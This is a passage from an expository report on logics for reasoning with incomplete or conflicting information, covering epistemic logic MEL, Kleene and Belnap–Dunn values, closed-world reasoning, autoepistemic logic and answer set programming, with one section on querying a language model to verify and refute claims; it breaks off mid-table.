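Its language has two levels. The lower level consists of ordinary statements about the world, built from basic claims with classical "not", "and" and "or". The upper level consists of statements about what an agent knows. Its smallest formulas are Kp for each lower-level statement p, and classical connectives combine these into longer ones. So ¬Kp, K¬p and K(p ∨ q) are all formulas of MEL. Two kinds of formula are missing: those with one K inside another, such as K¬Kp, and those that mix the levels, such as p ∧ ¬Kp. (The original papers write □ for K and allow it to stand for belief as well. Axiom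 T, which separates the two, mixes the levels and so can't be stated.)

A model is an epistemic state, the non-empty set E of worlds the agent hasn't ruled out, with no relation between them. Kp is true in E if p is true at every world in E, and the connectives work classically.

MEL adds three axioms to those of classical logic. The first two are K and D from the first section, with D now written as Kp → ¬K¬p. The third is Kp for every p that is a law of classical logic. The only rule is to infer B from A and "if A then B".

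With this rule, the axioms prove exactly the formulas that are true in every model, because MEL is classical logic with the formulas Kp as its basic claims. Any assignment of true or false to these formulas that respects the axioms determines a set E of worlds, those where everything the assignment marks as known is true. Axiom D guarantees that E contains at least one world, and axiom K guarantees that the agent knows nothing in E beyond what was marked.

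Banerjee, Dubois and Godo's *Possibilistic vs. Relational Semantics for Logics of Incomplete Information* describes MEL as a logic for reasoning about someone else's information. Suppose Mira talks to Tom and learns that he knows the café is open whenever the train is running (p → q), that he has read the board, and that he doesn't know that the café is open.

1. K(p → q)
2. Kp ∨ K¬p
3. ¬Kq
4. ¬Kp (from 1 and 3, by axiom K)
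5. K¬p (from 2 and 4)

Here the step from "Tom doesn't know that the train is running" to "Tom knows that it isn't running" is sound because line 2 provides the missing premise. Mira can draw this conclusion even though Tom never told her what was on the board.

MEL can't express knowledge about one's own knowledge, so negative introspection can't be stated in it. Its theorems are the formulas of its language that are theorems of S5, and the weaker logics of belief have the same theorems in this language. To describe the facts as well, Banerjee and colleagues add lower-level statements to the upper level and pair E with the actual world w. The formula p ∧ K¬p then means that the train is running and Tom thinks it isn't. If w must belong to E, axiom T holds and the logic agrees with S5. Every formula of S5 has an equivalent without nested K's, so for a single agent the logic can express everything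 S5 can.

Banerjee and colleagues consider these models more natural than Kripke's, in which what an agent knows may depend on which world is actual. They give the example of someone who has tossed a coin and hasn't looked. It would be odd if he knew the result when it was heads but not when it was tails. They are right about the coin, but Tom's knowledge does depend on the world, because he has read the board. MEL handles his case from Mira's perspective, by allowing her to consider two possible sets for Tom, one in which he knows that the train is running and one in which he knows that it is not.

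### Translating "unknown"

With MEL available, Kleene's values no longer have to be truth values. Ciucci and Dubois (2012), in *Three-valued logics for incomplete information and epistemic logic*, translate each of them into a formula. For a basic claim a:

| Kleene's value for a | In MEL |
|---|---|
| true | Ka |
| false | K¬a |
| unknown | ¬Ka ∧ ¬K¬a |
| true or unknown | ¬K¬a |
| false or unknown | ¬Ka |

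The tables then determine the translation of longer statements. "a or b" is marked true exactly when Ka ∨ Kb, and "a and b" exactly when Ka ∧ Kb. Kleene's "if a then b", which is short for "not a, or b", is marked true exactly when K¬a ∨ Kb. So the agent must know b unless she has ruled out a, which is a stronger condition than knowing that a implies b.

The translation also explains why Kleene's table does not always mark "a or not a" true. The formula is marked true exactly when Ka ∨ K¬a holds, that is, when the agent knows whether a. Kleene's table is right to leave this open. K(a ∨ ¬a), which the first section distinguished from Ka ∨ K¬a, is an axiom of MEL. Three-valued logic writes both formulas as "a or not a", but line 1 of Dubois's proof is about K(a ∨ ¬a), while Kleene's table is about Ka ∨ K¬a.

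Kleene's language has no formula in which K stands in front of anything longer than a basic claim or its negation. Suppose Mira knows that her train leaves from platform 1 (a) or platform 2 (b) but not both, while a newcomer knows only that it can't leave from both.

| Traveller | Worlds left in | a | b | "a or b" in Kleene's logic | K(a ∨ b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | platform 1; platform 2 | unknown | unknown | unknown | true |
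| The newcomer | platform 1; platform 2; neither | unknown | unknown | unknown | false |

Kleene's logic gives the two travellers the same marks throughout, although Mira can safely wait on the stairs between the two platforms. A single formula in MEL can describe her state completely: she knows that exactly one of a and b is true, and she has ruled out neither (¬K¬a ∧ ¬K¬b). Her set of worlds is the only one that satisfies this formula. Kleene's logic can therefore be translated into MEL, but not the other way round. Ciucci and Dubois find the same limit in the three-valued logics of Łukasiewicz, Gödel and Nelson, which all translate into the part of MEL where K applies only to basic claims and their negations.

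They also point out that a three-valued negation that agrees with the classical one on true and false has only one thing left to decide, namely the negation of "unknown". That gives three negations, and the translation shows how they relate to "not known" and "known to be false":

| Negation of "unknown" | "Not a" is true when | "Not a" is false when | "a or not a" always true? | "a and not a" always false? |
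|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | K¬a | ¬K¬a | no | yes |
| unknown (Kleene's ~) | K¬a | Ka | no | no |
| true | ¬Ka | Ka | yes | no |

So the top row is "known to be false" and the bottom row is "not known", and they obey the same laws as K¬ and ¬K in the section on negations built from K. Kleene's ~a is true when a is known to be false, as in the top row, and false when a is known, as in the bottom row. It has no classical value when the agent knows neither that a is true nor that a is false.

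### When the sources disagree

A set of worlds that must contain at least one world can't represent two sources that contradict each other. Ciucci and Dubois (2019), in *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information*, therefore use several sets, one for each source. A statement is then

- *supported* if some source's information implies it and no source's implies its negation,
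- *rejected* if it is the other way round,
- *conflicting* if there are sources of both kinds,
- *unknown* if there are none of either kind.

These four cases look like Belnap's values, but they apply directly to every statement, not just to basic claims. An example with three sources and three claims, a, b and c, shows the difference. Source 1 reports "a or c" and "not b". Source 2 reports "not a" and that b and c are either both true or both false. Source 3 reports a and b. The last column gives the value from Belnap's tables if the computer accepts only reports about a, b or c individually. In that case, a and b are "both" and c is "neither".

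| Statement | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Status | Belnap's tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | silent | silent | silent | unknown | neither |
| a and b | denies | denies | asserts | conflicting | both |
| a or c | asserts | silent | asserts | supported | true |
| a and not b | silent | denies | denies | rejected | both |
| c or not c | asserts | asserts | asserts | supported | neither |

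In the last row the tables again miss a classical law. In the row for "a and not b", Belnap's tables combine source 3's report of a with source 1's report of "not b" and count the conjunction as supported, although source 3 denies "not b" and source 1 has never reported a. No single source supports the conjunction, and two reject it.

The logic for these models has the same two-level language as MEL, but replaces K with an operator S that means "at least one source's information implies". If p implies q, then Sp implies Sq, and S holds of every classical law and of no contradiction. But Sp and Sq together don't imply S(p ∧ q). So Sp and S¬p can both be true, and a conflict over the train doesn't spread to the café, even though both levels use classical negation. With a single source, that inference becomes valid and the logic is MEL again.

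Ciucci and Dubois show that Belnap and Dunn's logic can be translated into this one so that the same conclusions follow from the same premises. In the translation, S again stands directly in front of basic claims and their negations. We can therefore use either logic to work out what follows from reports about basic claims, but only the larger one can express a report such as source 1's "a or c". The larger logic requires a computer to store sets of worlds, or formulas that describe them, while Belnap's requires only two entries for each claim.

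### Adding knowledge to the four values

One can also keep the four values and add K. Levesque's account of explicit belief, discussed in the section on unawareness, took a step in this direction by using situations that may support a claim, its negation, both or neither. In *Knowledge and ignorance in Belnap–Dunn logic*, Kozhemiachenko and Vashentseva argue that the usual way of adding K doesn't work.

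The usual approach keeps the conditions from possible-worlds models, but each world now assigns every basic claim one of the four values. Kp is true if p is at least true at every world the agent hasn't ruled out, and false if p is at least false at one of them. ("At least true" covers both "true" and "both".) An example with two worlds shows the problem. Mira knows that the station's computer holds a report that the train is running (p), but she doesn't know whether it also holds a report that the train is cancelled.

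| | At world s | At world t |
|---|---|---|
| Value of p | true | both |
| Kp | both | both |
| Mira knows whether p | false | false |

Kp is true at both worlds, because each contains a report in favour of p. But Mira doesn't know whether p, although in the ordinary logic of knowledge anyone who knows p also knows whether p. With two values, knowing whether p means that p has the same value at every world the person hasn't ruled out. Kozhemiachenko and Vashentseva keep this condition for four values, and p doesn't meet it here, because p is "true" at s and "both" at t.

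They replace K with an operator ■ that has stricter conditions:

- ■p is true if p is at least true at every world left in, and p has the same value at all of them.
- ■p is false if p is at least false at one of these worlds, or if it is at least true at one and not at another.

In Mira's case, ■p is simply false. ■ also restores the connection with knowing whether p, which is now equivalent to "■p or ■~p". In models where the worlds fall into groups, as in S5, ■ obeys axiom T and both introspection principles. If every claim is just true or just false at every world, ■ and K are the same.

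The new operator loses a principle that K had, that whoever knows a conjunction knows its parts. Suppose the values are as follows.

| | At world s | At world t |
|---|---|---|
| p | both | true |
| q | true | both |
| p and q | both | both |

The conjunction has the same value at both worlds, so ■(p ∧ q) is true. But p and q each change value, so neither ■p nor ■q is true. Kozhemiachenko and Vashentseva accept this. Mira knows that there is a conflict somewhere in "p and q" without knowing which part it affects. The principle fails only in such cases. If ■(p ∧ q) is true and not also false, ■p and ■q are true as well.

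Whether ■ is the better operator depends on the question. If Mira wants to know whether anybody has reported that the train is running, K gives the right answer and ■ the wrong one. If she wants to know the claim's status once all the reports are in, ■ is right. Someone deciding whether to run for the platform needs the second kind of answer, so K is misleading as a general account of knowledge here.

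### Ignorance with four values

With ■ in place of K, ignorance takes several forms:

- Unknown truth: p ∧ ~■p.
- Not knowing whether p: ~(■p ∨ ■~p).
- Disbelieving ignorance, written **I**p: p is at least true at the actual world, and at every *other* world the agent leaves in, p is at least false and always has the same value.

The third operator goes back to Kubyshkina and Petrolo, who called it "factive ignorance". It describes the woman from the first section, who believes that her brother is in Rome when he is not. The operator W for false belief also describes her, but W is never true of an agent who obeys axiom T, whereas **I** can be, because it sets the actual world aside. One law of **I** is that **I**p implies p. It also obeys two other laws: someone who is ignorant of p and of q in this way is also ignorant of "p or q", and if p is true and implies r, anyone ignorant of r is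 also ignorant of p. None of K, ■ and **I** can define either of the others.

The only negation in this language is ~, so "~■p" is true only if something counts against the agent's knowing p. Suppose no source has reported anything about p at any world Mira hasn't ruled out. Then p is "neither" at all those worlds, and so ■p and ~■p are also "neither". Nor is it true that Mira doesn't know whether p, or that she has either of the other two forms of ignorance. This logic therefore can't express the fact that an agent with no information about p doesn't know p. The first section introduced ¬Kp for this case, and a four-valued logic can recover it only by adding a classical negation alongside ~, as Odintsov and Wansing do in BK.

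The logic has no theorems for the same reason. If every claim is "neither" at every world, every formula is too, including "either Mira knows p or she doesn't". Kozhemiachenko and Vashentseva see one advantage in this, because they think knowledge should rest on the facts an agent has. In ordinary logics of knowledge, everybody knows that "p and not p" is false, even people with no information about p. In this logic, such people need not know it.

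### Asking a language model twice

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) built a version of Belnap's computer, originally a thought experiment, that uses a large language model as its source of information. Such models contain wide general knowledge but produce contradictions, so a reasoning system that relies on them needs a logic in which a contradiction does not entail every statement.

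The usual way to check a claim with a language model is to ask once whether it is true. Allen and colleagues instead ask the model in separate prompts whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. The model must include a fixed phrase in each answer, such as "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY", and a program turns the phrases into a pair of values.

| Verify? | Refute? | What the pair indicates |
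|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the model supports the claim |
| no | yes | the model rejects the claim |
| yes | yes | its answers are inconsistent |
| no | no | it can settle the matter neither way |

If an answer contains neither phrase, for example because the request timed out, the program records a third value, "undefined", which makes nine possible pairs. Because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, the program asks repeatedly and takes the majority answer. It then stores the pair permanently so a claim can't change its value during a proof.

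Allen and colleagues tested the method on claims derived from GPQA and SimpleQA, two sets of questions with known answers. It raised the macro-F1 score by about 6 percentage points on both, compared with asking once. For each kind of judgement, this score combines the share of the judge's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, then averages over the kinds. The method also judged fewer claims, because it abstains when the two answers conflict or when the model can neither verify nor refute the claim. Skipping doubtful cases usually improves results on the rest, so some of the improvement may come from abstaining and not from the second question.

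They also connected the language model to an automatic reasoner for a logic that allows both gaps and contradictions, and applied it to a collection of statements about the safety of medicines. From 228 statements entered by hand or from other sources, the reasoner inferred 712 more. It found 92 contradictions that corresponded to medically significant errors, such as inferring that opioids are not addictive or that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. In classical logic, any one of these contradictions would have implied every statement. Here none of them did, so they served as a list of errors to correct.

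The guarantee in the paper's title covers the reasoning, not the answers. The reasoner derives all and only what follows from the pairs it receives, but if the language model confidently verifies a falsehood and fails to refute it, the reasoner treats that falsehood as simply "true".

The pair "no, no" also covers more than missing information. The paper's main example is the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The model answered that it could not verify the claim, because people had reached the continent long before, and could not refute it, because the date is correct for European exploration. The model had all the relevant dates, and the doubt was about what "discovered" means. The claim is therefore like the one about Paul's height, not the one about George's marital status, and the pair alone doesn't show which kind of doubt is involved.

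## How do rule-based systems draw conclusions from missing information?

A timetable computer doesn't need to mark anything "unknown" if its list of trains is complete. It stores only the trains that run and answers "no" about every other train. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) called this policy the *closed-world assumption*. In the paper's example, someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the flight doesn't connect the two cities. Later systems let a programmer apply the assumption to one question at a time.

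### Lists that leave nothing out

Reiter illustrates the assumption with a database of four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). It has four entries: a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. The intuitive answer to "Who doesn't teach B?" is c and d, but the entries don't imply this in ordinary logic, where a missing entry proves nothing. To get that answer, someone would have to add the eight negative facts, and in a realistic database the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones.

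Under the closed-world assumption, nobody has to write down negative facts. For every basic claim p about the listed objects, if p doesn't follow from the stored information, the database counts as also containing ¬p. Conclusions then follow from this expanded database by ordinary logic.

This is the step from ¬Kp to K¬p, which the first section showed cannot be a general law of knowledge. It holds here because settling every basic claim leaves only one possible world. Reiter states that the method "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school's secretary is unsure whether a teaches C and leaves the entry out, the database will treat the claim as false.

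Partial information can even produce a contradiction under the closed-world assumption. Suppose the database contains only "the 9.15 leaves from platform 1 or platform 2". Neither "it leaves from platform 1" nor "it leaves from platform 2" follows, so the assumption adds the negation of each, and together these contradict the original statement. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database that contains only facts, prohibitions ("not both A and B") and rules of the form "if A and B, then C".

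A related method was already in use. In 1975 the programming language Prolog acquired *negation as failure*, which derives "not A" when the attempt to prove A fails. By the logic of the time this was a mistake, since Prolog's rules never imply a negative statement. Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017), in *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming*, describe a situation in which it is valid:

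1. The information settles A: either A or ¬A follows from it.
2. The search procedure finds a proof of A if there is one.
3. The search ends without a proof.
4. So A doesn't follow (from 2 and 3).
5. So ¬A follows (from 1 and 4).

A published timetable meets both conditions. The railway company lists every scheduled train, and the list is short enough to search. Mira can therefore conclude that there is no scheduled 9.25. She can't reason this way about delays if staff enter them only when they have time, because then line 1 is false, however thorough the search.

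### "I would know if I had one"

Most people can say at once whether they have an elder brother, even if nobody has told them that they don't. Robert Moore explained that if I had an elder brother, I would know about him, and since I know of none, I have none. In *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic* (1985), he developed *autoepistemic logic* for this kind of reasoning, in which an ideally rational agent draws conclusions from what she does and does not believe.

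The agent starts from premises that may contain the operator B, "I believe that". A *stable expansion* is a set of beliefs she could hold on the basis of those premises alone. It contains exactly what follows from the premises together with a true account of the set itself: Bq for every q in it, and ¬Bq for every q outside it. The definition is circular, so the usual way to find an expansion is to guess one and check it. In terms of worlds, the check has three steps:

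1. Guess the set E of worlds the agent leaves in.
2. Use E to decide whether each claim that begins with B is true.
3. Find the worlds where all the premises are then true. E gives a stable expansion if these are exactly the worlds in E.

Let b be "I have an elder brother". The only premise is b → Bb (if I have an elder brother, I believe that I do), and there are two possible worlds, one with a brother and one without.

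| Guess for E | Bb | Worlds where b → Bb is true | Stable expansion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| both worlds | false | without a brother | no |
| with a brother | true | both | no |
| without a brother | false | without a brother | yes |

The empty set is not a stable expansion. In the only stable expansion, the agent believes that she has no elder brother. She draws this conclusion from her premise that she would know if she had one, so it doesn't depend on a general closed-world assumption. She would be foolish to adopt the same premise about third cousins.

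Some premises lead to no expansion or to more than one. In *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński compare the second and third premises in this table with "This sentence is false" and "This sentence is true".

| Premise | In words | Stable expansions |
|---|---|---|
| p → Bp | If p were true, I would believe it | one: she believes ¬p |
| ¬Bp → p | If I don't believe p, it is true | none |
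| Bp → p | If I believe p, it is true | two: she has no opinion, or she believes p |

The last expansion is hard to defend because the agent's only reason to believe p is that she believes it. Denecker and his co-authors argue that this expansion conflicts with Moore's own idea of the premises as rules of inference, since a rule that yields p only when p is already a theorem cannot apply until something else proves p.

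### Guessing a set of beliefs and checking it

Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz avoided such self-supporting beliefs in 1988, when they gave a meaning to programs with negation as failure. A program is a list of rules such as

bus ← train, not running.

The claim on the left of a rule is its *head*, and the conditions on the right are its *body*. A rule without a body is a *fact*. The *default negation* "not running" holds when there is no ground for "running".

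Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, sets out the definition. Choose a set X of claims, which is a guess at everything the agent believes, and simplify the program in the light of X:

1. Delete every rule whose body contains "not C" for some C in X. If the agent believes C, the rule is useless to her.
2. Delete the remaining conditions that begin with "not". If she doesn't believe C, "not C" is trivially satisfied.

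The result is the *reduct* of the program. It contains no "not", so there is a smallest set that satisfies all its rules, which we can find by starting from the facts and applying the rules until nothing new appears. If this smallest set is X, then X is an *answer set* (also called a stable model).

For example, a travel program might contain one fact and two rules:

- listed
- running ← listed, not cancelled
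- bus ← not running

| Guess X | Reduct | What follows from the reduct | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| listed, running | listed; running ← listed | listed, running | yes |
| listed, bus | listed; running ← listed; bus | listed, running, bus | no |
| listed, running, bus | listed; running ← listed | listed, running | no |
| listed, cancelled, bus | listed; bus | listed, bus | no |

The second guess fails because it omits a belief that the agent's rules force on her. The third and fourth each contain an unsupported belief. Gelfond and Yulia Kahl sum up the requirement in their textbook as "Believe nothing you are not forced to believe."

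The rule p ← p now has only one answer set, the empty one, so a belief can no longer support itself. The rule p ← not p still has no answer set, for the same reason that Moore's second premise has no expansion, and the pair p ← not q and q ← not p still has two, {p} and {q}. "Not p" is tested against one answer set at a time, so a rule that depends on what holds in all answer sets needs the knowledge operator described in the next section.

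### Crossing the railway

In these programs a claim that is missing from the answer set counts as false. Gelfond and Lifschitz explained in 1991 why this isn't enough, with an example usually credited to the computer scientist John McCarthy. A school bus may cross the railway tracks if no train is approaching. One way to write this is

cross ← not train.

A driver who hasn't looked has no ground for "train", so this rule sends her across. The rule should require evidence that the track is clear:

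cross ← ~train.

Here ~ is strong negation, which works much as it does in Nelson's logics. A program contains ~train only if ~train is a fact or the head of a rule.

| What the driver has learned | cross ← not train | cross ← ~train |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, because she hasn't looked | cross | don't cross |
| no train is coming (~train) | cross | cross |
| a train is coming (train) | don't cross | don't cross |

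The rules differ only in the first row, where information is missing, so choosing a negation means deciding what should happen in that case. In other settings the first kind of rule is right. Alferes, Pereira and Przymusinski, in *Strong and Explicit Negation in Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Logic Programming*, give the rule that a court should acquit anyone charged with a crime unless there is sufficient evidence of guilt, written acquitted ← charged, not guilty. They also point out that nobody should write guilty ← not innocent.

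Gelfond and Lifschitz called their second negation "classical". Alferes and colleagues consider the name unfortunate, because real classical negation would lead to the wrong conclusions when information is missing. Suppose an employer hires everyone who is qualified and rejects everyone who is not. By excluded middle, each candidate is either qualified or not, so the employer hires or rejects every candidate, including those whose qualifications are unclear and who should be interviewed first.

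The definition of answer sets hardly changes. Rules may now contain *literals*, which are basic claims with or without ~, and an answer set may not contain both p and ~p. When a program has exactly one answer set, it can give three answers to the question whether p:

- *yes* if the answer set contains p,
- *no* if it contains ~p,
- *unknown* if it contains neither.

Gelfond and Lifschitz give the example of a program with the single rule ~q ← not p, which means that q is false if there is no evidence for p. The program's only answer set is {~q}, so the answer about q is "no" and the answer about p is "unknown".

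A programmer can still close the world for a single claim by adding the rule

~p ← not p.

Adding the rule ~p ← not p makes "not p" and ~p interchangeable in the bodies of other rules. The travel program could include such a rule for "listed", because the timetable is complete, and omit it for "late". Adding ~train ← not train to the careful crossing rule would make it as unsafe as the first crossing rule.

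"Unknown" can also serve as a condition in a rule. In an example from Gelfond and Lifschitz that Denecker and colleagues discuss, a school awards scholarships on the basis of grades and minority status, and its records are incomplete. One of its rules is

interview ← not eligible, not ~eligible.

Suppose a school's policy makes students eligible if they have high grades, or if they belong to a minority and have fair grades. Students whose grades are neither high nor fair are ineligible. The school interviews students whose eligibility it can't determine from the policy and its records. Mary has high grades, so she is eligible and the interview rule doesn't apply to her. Brit belongs to a minority, but the school has no record of her grades. David has fair grades and doesn't belong to a minority, a case the policy doesn't cover. The school therefore interviews both Brit and David, although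 better records would settle only Brit's case. Whether it interviews Mary is "unknown", because no rule tells the system to assume that a student isn't interviewed when it can't conclude that she is.

### From "false" to "not believed"

Whatever has been refuted should also count as not established, so ~p implies "not p". This holds for answer sets because a set that contains ~p can't contain p. The implication is the counterpart of K¬p → ¬Kp from the first section, and its converse also fails, as the example of the driver who hasn't looked shows.

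Alferes and colleagues work in a logic of beliefs in which "not p" means that the agent believes p to be false. They found two ways to make the principle hold, which have different consequences.

- With *strong negation*, the program gains the premise that p and ~p are never both true. The principle then follows.
- With *explicit negation*, there is no such premise. The principle itself becomes a rule, called *coherence*: from ~p, infer "not p".

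("Strong" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this report, where it covers both strong and explicit negation.) A premise can be used to reason in any direction, while coherence leads only from a refutation to a belief. Suppose that Keith and Paul have published many papers together, so at least one of them must be a good researcher, and that there is evidence that Paul is not. With strong negation, it follows that Paul is not a good researcher and that Keith is. With explicit negation, it follows only that the agent believes Paul is not a good researcher and therefore believes Keith is. If the university promotes only people who have been shown to be good researchers, whether Keith can be promoted depends on which negation is used.

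Their other example has one fact and three rules:

- god ← not ~god
- ~god ← not god
- ~church ← not god
- church

The first two rules are competing defaults about whether God exists. Under the third, a person who disbelieves in God doesn't go to church, but the last line states that this person does go. With strong negation, "church" rules out ~church, so the contrapositive of the third rule rules out disbelief in God, which leaves the conclusion that God exists. With explicit negation, nothing follows about God, because no rule with God in its head contains church.

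Alferes and colleagues prefer the second result for a practical reason. An interpreter that answers a question by following the rules for it, and then the rules for their conditions, would never reach the line about church. Such interpreters are efficient, but they are reliable only if unrelated rules can't change the answer. The resulting logic is weaker, since Keith doesn't follow from "Keith or Paul" and ~Paul. In answer sets the distinction disappears. The only answer set of the four-line program is {god, church}, since the alternative would contain both church and ~church.

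Unlike classical conditionals, program rules also don't imply their contrapositives. Gelfond and Lifschitz compare two programs that both contain the fact ~p. One adds p ← ~q and the other adds q ← ~p. These rules would be equivalent if ~ were classical negation and ← were "if", but the first program has the answer set {~p} and the second has {~p, q}. The same is true of default negation. Brass (2017), in *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases*, gives a library program in which a book is on loan if it is not available. Nothing in the program establishes that any book is available, so Prolog derives that the books are on loan. If the rule were instead "a book is available if it is not on loan" and there were no records of loans, Prolog would derive that every book is available.

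### What does "not" mean?

"Not q" in a program could mean that the agent has no ground for believing q, or simply that q is false. Gelfond and Lifschitz used the first meaning in their 1991 paper, while Keith Clark, who studied negation as failure in the 1970s, used the second. He treated a program as a set of definitions, so q is true only if some rule makes it true. Denecker and colleagues use the one-rule program p ← not q, whose only answer set is {p}, to show that neither reading is always right.

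| | Earthquake | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| q | the man's family is safe | Lincoln is alive |
| p | the man is unhappy | Lincoln is dead |
| "not q" as "he doesn't know that q" | right: he has no news and is unhappy | wrong: Lincoln could be both alive and dead |
| "not q" as "q is false" | wrong: it implies that his family is not safe | right: Lincoln is dead because he is not alive |

The definition of answer sets does not favour either reading, so two programmers can run the same program, get the same output and disagree about what it means.

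Scholars also disagree about what Gelfond and Lifschitz originally meant by "not A". According to Denecker and colleagues, Gelfond and Lifschitz's 1988 paper already takes it to mean "A is not known". Lierler argues that in that paper every claim outside the answer set counts as false, so the agent's beliefs describe exactly one state of the world and "not A" amounts to "A is not the case". On her account, the two readings differ only from 1991, when an answer set could contain neither a claim nor its negation.

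The practical case for the second reading comes mostly from *answer set programming*, which has used these programs to solve search problems since 1999. To colour a map so that neighbouring countries differ, a programmer writes rules whose answer sets correspond to the permitted colourings. *Negation in the Head of CP-logic Rules* (2013) calls the belief reading a poor match for such problems, since nobody in the problem has beliefs about the colours. *The informal semantics of Answer Set Programming* (2019) develops a reading without an agent and reports lively debates over how to express newer kinds of rule in terms of belief.

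Denecker and colleagues accept both readings but prefer definitions, which are precise and common in science, and they often find the belief reading hard to understand. Their case is good for map colouring and the timetable, where everything true is derivable and the two readings give the same results, but it doesn't extend to programs that use both negations. In the careless crossing rule, "not train" can't mean that no train is coming, because the example is about a situation where one may be coming. They themselves say that the scholarship program needs a logic of belief.

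*Refining Gelfond Rationality Principle* (2025) proposes different symbols for the two meanings. It uses ordinary negation, ¬, in rule bodies and gets the effect of default negation by requiring answer sets to be minimal. It reserves "not" for negation about what is known, which it evaluates over a whole collection of interpretations.

### Conclusions that new information removes

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, because existing proofs remain valid. Logics with this property are called *monotonic*. None of the systems in this section are monotonic. If we add the fact "cancelled" to the travel program, its answer set changes from {listed, running} to {listed, cancelled, bus}. The conclusion "running" disappears even though we deleted no facts or rules, because it depended on "not cancelled", which no longer holds.

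Which conclusions a system may have to withdraw when it gains information depends on where it allows "not". In Reiter's databases of facts and simple rules, positive answers follow by ordinary logic, so they survive any consistent addition. New information can overturn only negative answers, as a new entry for flight 103 would overturn the "no" about Toulouse. In the travel program, positive conclusions can also depend on missing information, so they too can be withdrawn.

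The standard example in the literature is a bird called Tweety. Moore (1983), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, describes how we assume that Tweety can fly and withdraw the assumption on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Reiter's *default logic* of 1980 handles this with a rule roughly like "if x is a bird, and nothing indicates that x can't fly, then x can fly". Konolige (1988), in *On The Relation Between Default and Autoepistemic Logic*, translated such rules into Moore's logic. For Tweety the translation is

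Bbird ∧ ¬B¬flies → flies.

Moore pointed out that the displayed formula differs in meaning from "most birds fly", a point that Denecker and colleagues develop in their paper on default logic. If Tweety is a penguin and the agent doesn't know it, the formula is false, but "most birds fly" is still true. The agent who concluded that Tweety flies therefore reasoned validly from a false premise. Similarly, a woman whose parents hid an elder brother from her was wrong to think that she would know if she had one.

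The difference matters when defaults conflict. Most Quakers are doves, most Republicans are hawks, and nobody is both a dove and a hawk. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Default logic allows two sets of beliefs, one in which Nixon is a dove and one in which he is a hawk. Denecker and his co-authors think it more rational to conclude neither, since at least one of the rules must fail for him.

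Rules sometimes yield too few conclusions. Suppose that most Swedes are blond, most Japanese people have black hair, and Boris is either Swedish or Japanese. It seems reasonable to conclude that his hair is blond or black, but neither rule applies because neither nationality has been established. Knowing that a or b is true, K(a ∨ b), does not imply knowing a or knowing b, Ka ∨ Kb. Kleene's tables also couldn't handle this difference.

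Conclusions from strong negation respond differently to new information. If a driver's program contains the fact ~train and "train" is then added, the two facts contradict each other and the program has no answer set, so someone has to decide which fact to delete. If the program had used "not train" instead, nothing would need to be deleted, because that assumption is dropped once "train" is added.

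A contradiction can also be a sign that a default assumption was wrong. Alferes and colleagues consider a program about a car, with the rule runs ← not broken and the fact ~runs. There is no evidence that the car is broken, so the rule gives "runs", which contradicts the fact. They withdraw the assumption "not broken" by adding the rule broken ← not broken. With answer sets the program would still have no solution, but in the semantics they use, the new rule makes "broken" undecided, which removes the contradiction. If the program also contains rules by which a flat tyre or a bad battery makes the car broken, the programmer can allow revisions only to the assumptions about the tyre and the battery. Removing the contradiction then gives two possible diagnoses.

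## Why do some rules need an explicit knowledge operator?

The scholarship program in the previous section correctly sent students with gaps in their records to an interview, but it fails when a record contains an "or". Suppose the college knows only that Mike's grades are fair or high. It doesn't know whether he belongs to a minority, so it can't tell whether he is eligible. It should therefore interview him, but the program doesn't reach that conclusion.

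### A student with fair or high grades

Gelfond (1994), in *Logic programming and reasoning with incomplete information*, uses this case to show the limits of default negation. For Mike, the program has five lines:

1. eligible ← high
2. eligible ← minority, fair
3. ~eligible ← ~fair, ~high
4. interview ← not eligible, not ~eligible
5. fair or high

An answer set must contain at least one of the alternatives in line 5 and, as before, nothing that the rules don't force on it. That leaves two answer sets:

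- If Mike's grades are high, line 1 makes him eligible and line 4 doesn't apply. The answer set is {high, eligible}.
- If his grades are fair, no rule yields "eligible" or "~eligible", so line 4 applies. The answer set is {fair, interview}.

A program with several answer sets answers "yes" to a question only if the claim is in all of them, and "no" only if its strong negation is in all of them. So the program answers "unknown" when asked whether Mike is eligible, and this is exactly the case in which the college wants an interview. But it also answers "unknown" when asked whether to interview him. *Refining the Semantics of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) traces the problem to default negation, which can reflect only what is missing from each answer set separately.

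A programmer can check from outside whether "eligible" is in every answer set by adding a *constraint*, a rule with an empty head that rules out any answer set that satisfies its body (Fandinno, Faber and Gelfond, 2021, *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications*). If the constraint forbids "eligible" and some answer set remains, Mike's eligibility doesn't follow. But no rule in the program can use the result of this check.

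### Conditions on all the answer sets at once

Gelfond (1991), in *Strong Introspection*, proposed programs that can use it, called *epistemic specifications*. Their rules may contain two operators:

- Kp holds in a collection of answer sets if p is in every one of them.
- Mp holds if p is in at least one of them.

The interview rule becomes

interview ← not K eligible, not K ~eligible.

A *world view* is a collection of answer sets that the program justifies as a whole. The 1991 definition contained a mistake, which Gelfond corrected in 1994, and the corrected version counts as the original definition below. It repeats the guess-and-check method for answer sets one level up:

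1. Guess a collection W.
2. Delete every rule that has a condition with K or M that is false in W.
3. Delete all other conditions with K or M, since they are true in W.
4. Work out the answer sets of the remaining program. W is a world view if it consists of exactly these answer sets.

| Guess W | K eligible | Interview rule | Answer sets of the remaining program | World view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
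| {high, eligible} | true | deleted | {high, eligible}, {fair} | no |
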